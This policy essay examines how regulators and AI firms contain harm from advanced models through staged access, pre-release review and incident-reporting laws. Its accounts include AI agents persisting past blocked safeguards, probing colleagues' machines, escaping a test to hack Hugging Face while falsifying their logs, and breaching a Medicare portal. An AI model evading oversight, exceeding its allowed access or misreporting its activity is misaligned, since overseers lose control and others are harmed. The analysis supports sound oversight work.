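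The record is still a reason not to ban the cars altogether. If Waymo's figure is right and its passengers would otherwise travel in ordinary cars, a complete ban would make injury crashes on those trips more than five times as frequent. The DMV could avoid a complete ban because it can permit the cars on some roads and not others. The FDA similarly narrows its permission. In Downing's study, it added 61 boxed warnings, while only 3 drugs left the market for safety reasons. Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT, by contrast, led OpenAI to block the whole service. A regulator with a more adjustable permit could have limited the service to adults while OpenAI built its age checks.

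### What let these regulators learn

Both regimes measure how much people use the product as well as how often it fails. Three cars in a construction zone indicate a much higher failure rate after a thousand miles than after 270 million. Rare harms take many miles to measure. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than average. Chatbot providers know how many conversations their users have, but outsiders learn that number and the share of conversations that go wrong mainly when providers choose to publish them.

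Companies must also report what goes wrong. California has long required companies that test driverless cars to report collisions, and drug makers must report serious side effects. Cruise lost its permits partly because of what it had failed to tell officials, so a company can face a heavier penalty for hiding a failure than for the failure itself. Similar duties are only beginning to apply to AI providers.

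A revocable permit gives a company a reason to send those reports and fix the faults only if the company expects the authority to act. The DMV took Waymo off the freeways even though nobody had been hurt on Highway 101, while the FDA usually leaves a drug on sale when a required study is years late. One reason may be that a Waymo passenger can take a slower route, whereas a patient may have no other treatment. A regulator can easily restrict a chatbot that only a few thousand people have tried, but it is likely to hesitate, as the FDA does, once a hundred million people rely on the chatbot for work or companionship.

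## Does limiting early access to AI models contain harm?

In staged access, a provider opens a new model to a few users first and then to more, deciding at each step whether to continue. While only a few hundred people have used the model, the provider can withdraw it without much protest. OpenAI and Anthropic each tried a version of this in 2026 and published some of the results. Limited access revealed problems that tests had missed while exposing few people to them. It was less effective when a model's actions reached people outside the group, or when the benefit depended on outsiders who could not work fast enough.

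### The three stages

Providers usually start with internal deployment, in which their own staff use the model. They then give access to selected outsiders, such as security researchers or a few business customers. General release comes last, with safeguards that refuse, block or monitor dangerous requests.

| Stage | Who decides | On what evidence | What the provider can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
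| Internal use | The company | Tests during and after training, and experience with earlier models | It can cut off its staff at once, but cannot undo anything the model has already done outside the company |
| Selected outsiders | The company, sometimes with a government | More tests, the staff's experience, and checks on who the outsiders are | It can close their accounts, but cannot take back what they have copied or learned |
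| General release with safeguards | The company, sometimes after a government review | The outsiders' findings, and attempts to break the safeguards | It can switch off a model that it hosts, but many people may rely on it by then; it cannot recall open weights |

With each stage of release, a provider has better evidence about its model, but its mistakes become harder to reverse. Releasing in small stages is therefore most useful when the provider can also restrict access again. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, but it published each version for download, so it could not recall the copies people had downloaded.

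### OpenAI's long-running model

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI had a general-purpose model that could work on a single problem for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored internal use of the model, and in July reported that it had then behaved in ways that evaluations had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got past the restriction.

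In one task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was supposed to solve. After a safeguard blocked its first attempt, it kept trying by other means. Many of the usual controls check one action at a time, so they could allow each action in a series that no user would have approved as a whole.

OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It turned the failures into new tests.
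- It trained the model to keep following its instructions during long tasks, because it had found that its models became worse at remembering them.
- It added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause the work and alert the user.
- It gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing, and more control over it.

Staff then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low-severity. OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks before its report.

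OpenAI's internal use of the model is a better example of learning from deployment than most public releases. The people who took the risk of using the model worked for the company that hoped to profit from it, and OpenAI changed the model before anyone else could use it. Running more of the same tests beforehand might not have helped, since the failures occurred in long tasks that those tests did not include.

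But the limit on access did not hold completely. During an internal evaluation, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's messaging system. The task came from a public contest in training small language models, and the contest's rules called for posting results on a public website. The model followed those rules and posted its work there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the new method. Six later record entries cite it, including one written by Opus 4.7, a model from the rival company Anthropic.

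Nobody was hurt, because the model posted only a good idea about training. If it had posted a customer's medical file, closing the post would have come too late to prevent harm. OpenAI had controlled who could give the model work, but not fully where the results could go. A provider has to control both when a model acts on its own.

All of this evidence comes from OpenAI. The company gives no figures on how many people used the model, how many tasks they set or how often the model misbehaved, so outsiders can't work out a failure rate before or after the changes. The replays were also imperfect, because the model did not always try the same thing twice. OpenAI made the "low severity" judgement itself, and an independent reviewer might have rated at least one of the incidents higher. In that incident, the model explored other machines on the company's network without a good reason and tried,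 unsuccessfully, to enter some that belonged to other employees.

### Mythos for defenders, Fable for everyone

Anthropic used limited access for a different purpose, to give defenders a head start. On 7 April 2026, it offered a preview of its most advanced model, Claude Mythos, to a group of large technology and cybersecurity firms. Nolan (2026) reports that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. The programme, Project Glasswing, let these firms look for flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

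In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) thought the restriction was justified. He notes that the preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers can use such flaws to break in and maintainers can repair them, so whoever learns of a flaw first has the advantage.

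Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its next underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards and was released for general use. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners. Fable's safeguards include smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block what looks like help with an attack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error.

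Staged access usually gives everyone the same model eventually, on different dates. Under this division, the public may never get Mythos, so access depends on who someone is and what they need the model for. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged its programmes for defenders into three tiers of access in October.

Fable's first general release lasted three days. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and the US government learned of the report. On 12 June, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that day.

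Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the directive. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and none had found a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic thought that a narrow failure did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. It still added a safeguard that blocks the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

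The episode shows that a provider can reverse even a general release within hours if it hosts the model. But because the government had no legal process for judging how serious a failed safeguard was, a problem with one kind of request stopped people from using Fable for anything. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out how. It has also begun to draft a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would cover how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

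### A head start with slow repairs

Finding a flaw protects people only once someone fixes it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of the ledger by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck. On 2 November 2026, almost seven months after Glasswing began, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

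The rate of fixes was not improving either. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 15 more fixes since early September, while Anthropic added 4,613 findings to the ledger.

These figures are probably too pessimistic. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, a German check of VulnCheck's analysis, notes that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. That is about 12% of the dashboard's 5,087 reports. The ledger also leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products, which may be the larger benefit. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it is not neutral, and neither is Anthropic.

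Even by the better figure, maintainers published only about 90 repairs a month on average. At that pace, they would need another four years to repair the flaws already reported, even if Anthropic sent them no new ones.

Repairs are slow partly because a person has to check each finding. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by 8 October, Anthropic's models had produced more than 29,000 possible flaws, and its staff had reviewed about 6,000 of them. Anthropic now lets open-source projects request a free scan and check the results themselves, which moves some of the work to volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of the reports he received and found that 19 did not describe security flaws and 6 described minor ones. Outside security firms had confirmed 94% of the roughly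 6,400 findings they checked, so curl may be unusual. But if many of the reports still awaiting repairs resemble Stenberg's, the software is less dangerous than the backlog suggests, and maintainers are wasting more of their time.

AI models cannot yet reliably repair security flaws. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two advanced models to repair six serious flaws (*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The models seldom fixed a flaw completely. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, and sometimes changed how the program worked. The researchers chose complicated flaws, so models may do better on simpler ones.

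Whether the head start helps depends on how soon attackers catch up. There is little sign of damage so far, since VulnCheck knows of attackers using only 2 of the 442 published flaws it has traced to Anthropic. But other models are improving quickly. On one academic test, language models went from finding less than 20% of the flaws in early 2025 to more than 85% in 2026. If a company released an unrestricted model as good as Mythos next spring, most of the flaws reported so far could still be unfixed.

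The head start would still be useful if maintainers had repaired the most dangerous flaws first, but a simple count can't show whether they did. The head start also creates a risk, because attackers would want to steal a list of several thousand unrepaired flaws. I think the figures support restricting access, but not the idea that more time alone will make software safe. A second year of restricted access would achieve much more if someone paid engineers to make the repairs.

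### Supervised trials in the EU

In the examples so far, companies chose the users and mostly judged the results themselves. Article 57 of the AI Act requires each EU country to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, where an authority supervises the trial, as Article 13 of the Framework Convention encourages. A provider agrees on a plan with the authority and tests its system for a limited time before putting it on the market. The authority can stop the trial if it finds a significant risk that can't be reduced. A provider that follows the plan in good faith will not be fined for breaking the Act, but it must still pay for any damage it causes to others. At the end, the authority writes a report that the provider can use to help show that its product meets the rules. Small companies get priority and normally pay nothing.

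Article 60 of the EU AI Act allows companies to test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a regulatory sandbox. A company that wants to try its hiring software on 400 real applicants, for example, needs approval from the market surveillance authority. In many cases, approval is automatic if the authority does not answer within 30 days. The test can last six months and be extended once by up to six more. The software's decisions must be reversible, so that the company can reconsider any applicant the software wrongly rejects.

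The applicants must also give informed consent under Article 61. The company has to tell them what the test is for, how long it will last and how they can ask it to disregard the software's decision. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. Police systems are exempt from the consent requirement where asking for consent would make the test impossible, but such a test must not harm the people involved.

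These rules meet several of van de Poel's conditions for a responsible experiment that ordinary releases don't meet, including consent, withdrawal and reversibility. But consent may be weaker than it looks, because an applicant who badly needs the job may worry that refusing will count against them, even if the form says it won't.

The larger limitation is that the rules on real-world testing cover only systems with a defined high-risk use, such as a chatbot that helps a welfare office assess claims. The provider of the general-purpose model behind the chatbot could not tell participants what the test was for. It is also too early to say how much harm the national sandboxes prevent, because the original deadline for them was August 2026.

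### The US review before release

The United States has instead concentrated on the most capable models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, asking officials to design a voluntary review. Under this review, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which adds a stage between internal use and release to selected outsiders. Officials use classified tests to assess how much the model could help with cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the review covers. The government also helps to choose the trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

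The length of the review was a compromise. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Officials completed the detailed terms in August but did not publish them. Axios' August *Scoop* (2026) describes them, citing several people briefed on White House meetings about the terms. The review covers closed models (those whose parameters the developer does not release) if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the terms do not clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and records who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to public release. Reviewing a model at that stage gives officials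 a better idea of what the public will get, but by then the company has usually tested it internally and has a strong commercial reason to launch it.

The terms exclude open models, which seems backwards if the purpose is to contain harm, because nobody can undo an open release. The government may have had other reasons, including not wanting to restrict American open-source developers. The review also does not reach foreign companies that do not want to take part. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes an adviser who thinks the review was never the right tool for advanced open models from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba.

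People still disagree about how voluntary the review is. OpenAI had planned a general launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, two weeks after the government had forced Fable offline, it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said it changed the plan at the government's request. The administration cleared the model for broad release by 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that no company could ignore what had happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already reached much the same view.

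The delay to GPT-5.6 was short, so it probably did little damage. But outsiders can't tell whether it did any good, because the tests are classified and the government does not publish the terms. The terms were still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models they covered and who had access to them. The review also covers only a narrow set of dangers, such as cyberattacks, so a model that would encourage a suicidal teenager in a long conversation could still pass.

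### Who gets early access

A restricted model is valuable, so the people who choose its first users have power over everyone else. A bank with access to Mythos can repair its systems months before a smaller competitor. Under the American rules, officials help choose the first users. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could in theory give one political party's committee early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other's.

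According to Fortune (2026), only a handful of firms were present when officials discussed the US terms, and smaller and open-source laboratories also fear that customers will see the "government-approved" models of their largest competitors as the safe choice. Axios' September *Scoop* (2026) reports that even the firms present could not take copies of the terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left and right that wants the government to publish them.

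Much of this objection is about secrecy, which a government could address by publishing the criteria for access, telling rejected applicants why they were rejected, and letting them appeal. The independent board that some academics have proposed for early access to models would also help. The EU's rule giving small companies priority access to sandboxes is another partial remedy.

People can also sometimes benefit from a model without having access to it. A volunteer who maintains a small program doesn't need Mythos if Anthropic scans the program and sends a good report, though Stenberg's experience suggests that the quality of the report matters a great deal. A few large firms would still have the tool, which is unfair but perhaps tolerable if the alternative is to give it to criminals as well.

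### Harms that small groups miss

The first users are few and seldom typical. Suppose 2,000 employees each have 50 conversations a week with a new chatbot for ten weeks, and none of the million conversations does any harm. By the rule of three, if the public has a billion conversations a week, up to 3,000 of them could still be harmful.

This calculation also overestimates the trial's usefulness, because it assumes that the employees resemble the public. The employees are working adults who know a lot about AI. They include few people who will ask the chatbot whether life is worth living, and almost no young teenagers. Similarly, Glasswing's partners are security experts, so their experience shows a good deal about cyberattacks but almost nothing about how a model affects lonely people.

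Supporters of staged access can reply that they never expected the first group to find everything. A small trial is good at revealing common faults, and the long-running model's faults were common enough for OpenAI's staff to notice. It also helps when one failure could be very serious, because fewer people have the chance to cause it. Detecting rare or slow-building harms requires later stages, with a million users and then ten million, and someone has to look for the harm at each stage. The worked example of a limited trial showed that a trial with a low chance of detecting harm can be worse than not releasing the capability.

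The provider should record which harms its first users could not have revealed. For example, if no teenagers took part, finding no harm during early access is not a reason to remove the safeguards for teenagers.

### When internal use is the danger

Staged access is based on the assumption that the first stage is the safest. That is reasonable for a chatbot that only answers questions, because bad advice can hurt only those who get it. It is less reasonable for a model that acts on its own, because employees may use it with fewer safeguards than the public would have and close to the company's most sensitive systems. While only insiders could use OpenAI's long-running model, it put its work on a public website. Axios also mentions an OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Claude Mythos 5 affected real people during a UK government test.

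Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). The companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

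The argument for keeping a model internal is that criminals cannot reach it to misuse it. The company can also monitor every task, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model and difficult once a hundred million people use it. But Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

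Anthropic seems right that keeping a model inside the company protects the public against people who would misuse it, but gives much less protection against a model that misbehaves by itself. Someone may also steal the model. And the company would have an ability that nobody else had, which could be worrying even if the model did exactly what it was told. For instance, a company that used such a model to find flaws in other firms' software would have to be trusted not to exploit those flaws.

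Outsiders also have little chance to notice a problem at this stage. The Framework Convention largely exempts research on systems that are not yet available to users. The American review limits employees' access for up to 30 days, but only for models that a company chooses to submit. Axios found that the review has no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before release. If a company never plans to release a model, no launch would trigger the review.

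In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a law requiring a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Amodei does not support a general pause.

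Using a model to help develop its successor is singled out because mistakes could compound. Suppose a model has a hidden tendency to overstate how well its work has gone, and the company lets it help design and test its successor. The successor may have the same fault, and the tests may be worse at revealing it. Waiting gives people time to find the fault before it can affect the successor.

Two or three months would be long enough to find some faults but not others. Glasswing's partners had the Mythos preview for about nine weeks before Anthropic released Fable, and most of the repairs had still not been made by then. OpenAI found its model's persistence only by letting people use it, so leaving the model unused for 90 days might not have revealed it. The wait would be much more useful if employees and outside evaluators spent it giving the model long, realistic tasks on systems it could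 not damage. The proposal's inside evaluators would help with this if the company could not choose them or hide the results from them.

A company that waited alone could also lose three months to its competitors, which is a good reason to make the wait a legal duty for all. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would write rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is fair, since a rich company can withstand a 90-day delay more easily than a new one can. But the wait would apply only to much stronger models, which few new companies can afford to build, and a government could set the rules itself instead of leaving them to the companies that asked for them.

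## Do monitoring and reporting duties after release work?

Amodei's waiting period would give evaluators time to find faults before a model helps build its successor. Once a model is in use, lawmakers rely mostly on post-market duties, which require the provider to monitor the model, report serious incidents to an authority, and fix the problem. The EU and California impose such duties on developers of the most capable models, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. The duties have had little visible effect so far. Most of what the public knows about the AI incidents of 2026 came from companies that chose to publish it, investigators those companies let in, and journalists.

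For a reporting duty to reduce harm, five things have to happen in order:

1. Someone notices the harm, or the behaviour that could cause it.
2. Someone recognises it as an incident that the law covers.
3. The provider reports it in time.
4. The authority has people who can understand the report.
5. Something changes as a result, such as the model, its safeguards or what other companies test for.

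If each of the five steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence works about a third of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.33). A short deadline improves only the third step. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, worries most about the last step. Researchers have built many tools for finding risks but have done much less to ensure that findings reach someone who can act on them in time.

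### What the EU requires

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

Under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrections. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports for the companies that signed it. The deadlines count from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start the count.

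| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, such as theft of its parameters | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. It must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

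These duties also cover harm to a single person, which the Code's pre-release checks mostly do not. If a signatory has good reason to suspect that its chatbot contributed to a teenager's suicide, it must report this within ten days.

Articles 72 and 73 set similar duties for high-risk systems. In practice these duties will start with the rest of the high-risk rules, in December 2027 for systems in the listed fields. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened, normally within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

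Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how its system performs for as long as people use it. Article 55 does not say how thoroughly the provider of a general-purpose model must look for problems. The Code fills part of this gap, because signatories agree to check outside sources such as news and police reports, and to give users and other companies a way to report problems.

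The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93, it can then request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can face a fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

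### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that the requests went to more than 30 providers and covered the safety of the most advanced models and, separately, copyright.

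On 11 September, after a summer of reports about misbehaving agents, a Commission spokesman told journalists that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over particular incidents, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in October. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

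As far as outsiders know, the Commission has not yet fined a provider or restricted a model under these powers. Four months is a short time, and an authority should find out what is wrong with a product before recalling it. Staffing is a more lasting worry. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. That is roughly one person for each provider that got a letter, and the same people also have to test models and read incident reports.

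### Three state laws

The United States has no federal equivalent. Mehta proposes that two federal bodies, the export-control bureau and the government's AI testing centre, collect incident reports, but neither has a mandate to require them. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the governor's Office of Emergency Services. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists four kinds: model tampering that causes serious harm, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The report can be short, but according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the developer must explain why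 the incident qualifies, describe it plainly, and state whether it involved internal use of the model.

The two newer laws, in New York and Illinois, follow California's pattern. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes New York's, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's.

| Law | Companies covered | Incident reports | Audits and penalties |
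|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | No compulsory audit; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Within 72 hours | No compulsory audit; up to $1 million for a first violation |
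| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large developers | Required | Independent audit every year from 2028 |

The Illinois audit looks like the most useful of these differences. An auditor could check whether a company searches for incidents at all, and whether it wrongly ruled out any it found. New York's shorter deadline helps only after a company has found an incident and recognized that it counts.

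The penalties are small. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue, whereas the EU's 3% fine would be $600 million. A large company may care more about publicity and lawsuits.

Even some opponents of heavy regulation support this kind of law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

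### The hack that did not count

The hack in that title is the best test of SB 53 so far. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that in June and July 2026, agents taking an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI exploited a software flaw to reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test. The agents left secret messages for one another on a message board and falsified parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 of them found the board, and 700 joined the attack.

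An official from California's emergency office told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The incidents that must be reported under SB 53 mostly involve death, injury or catastrophe, and must happen outside an evaluation. The office later said that lawmakers did not intend the law to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

The official may well have read the statute correctly. If so, its threshold is in the wrong place, because the law was written partly to detect loss of control and this case is very close to what people mean by that. Hundreds of agents had escaped from a test, hidden what they were doing and attacked another company. The law failed at the second step, since OpenAI knew about the hack and had no duty to tell the state.

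The public learned the details because OpenAI published them and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. The investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. An authority with legal powers would not have had to accept those limits. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation.

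### SB 53's first year

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can't easily find out, because incident reports are exempt from public-records laws and the emergency office publishes only an anonymised summary once a year, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report may describe a flaw that nobody has repaired. But until the first summary appears, the public can't tell how many incidents have been reported, or whether any have.

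Outsiders can check whether companies publish what they promised. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, thinks OpenAI may have broken California's AI safety law by releasing models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

Employees are often the first to notice a problem, and SB 53 protects some of those who speak up. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer who sees something alarming but does not qualify for protection has a strong reason to keep quiet.

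The most thorough assessment of the first year is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from a Carnegie Endowment group. It regards SB 53 mainly as a way of producing evidence for later laws. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose what they know, and the state checks those disclosures. This design goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Ziosi and colleagues think it was a critical first step, but that California still needs stronger independent evaluation and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also think that how the state sorts incident reports will shape the system for years.

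Checking is therefore weaker than disclosure, though disclosure also started from a low level. Shortly before the law took effect, a Stanford group that tracks the industry found that only three of 13 companies regularly produced incident reports, according to CalMatters (2025).

### The Medicare breach

In an Australian case, each step took time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

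| Period | What happened | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI had not yet documented the breach | Up to 54 |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI knew but had not told the Australian government | At least 29 |
| 10 to 19 September | The news travelled from an agency inbox to the prime minister's office | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It then wrote to an inbox where the agency that runs Medicare collects security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said its own delay was because it wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account. It accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and apologised in its *How we will do better for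 Australia* (2026).

Counting from 12 August, a 15-day deadline would have brought the report forward by two weeks, and a 72-hour deadline by 26 days. No reporting deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, because the company hadn't yet noticed the problem. Better monitoring or an alarm on the portal itself might have. Governments also need a dedicated contact for such reports. One with staff on duty at night would have saved most of the last nine days and cost very little.

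Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government plans a dedicated AI regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents or for refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has accepted 18 recommendations from a review by its own agencies. One suggests a crime of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a model does harm and the company that developed it has not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Another is for the government to consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of both misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

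That wording is broader than California's and would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack. But the head of the Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people who can investigate serious AI incidents, which the plan does not yet make clear.

The agent that broke into the portal was not a public product. A duty that starts at release would not have covered it, so a good reporting law has to cover internal deployment.

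### What companies disclose voluntarily

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). This is more than any law required, and other companies can use the cases to design tests. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their systems got into other organisations' computers without permission.

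Still, the 19 cases can't be converted into a failure rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many runs it searched for each type of misbehaviour or how many incidents the search would miss. A company that searches harder will find more incidents and appear more dangerous than a rival that does not search. Voluntary disclosure therefore puts careful companies at a disadvantage, and it can also bring lawsuits. Comparisons would be fairer if every company had to search to the same standard.

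Honest disclosure can also give the wrong impression. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, not because of Anthropic's safeguards. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

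METR could reach that conclusion because Anthropic let it see the withheld examples. Someone reading only the public report could not have done so, and another company might refuse such access. I think this is better evidence for compulsory audits than any of the scandals, because the public had too favourable a picture even though the company was cooperating.

### Models that nobody can recall

The Commission's strongest power, to have a model withdrawn or recalled, works poorly for open-weight models. Under the AI Act, withdrawing a system means stopping its further supply, while recalling it means getting it back or disabling it for those who already have it. Once people have downloaded a model, its provider can only withdraw it.

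The first step often fails as well, because the publisher of an open model doesn't see how people use it. Suppose pupils run such a model on a laptop to make sexual pictures of a classmate. The school may call the police, but nobody is likely to tell the publisher.

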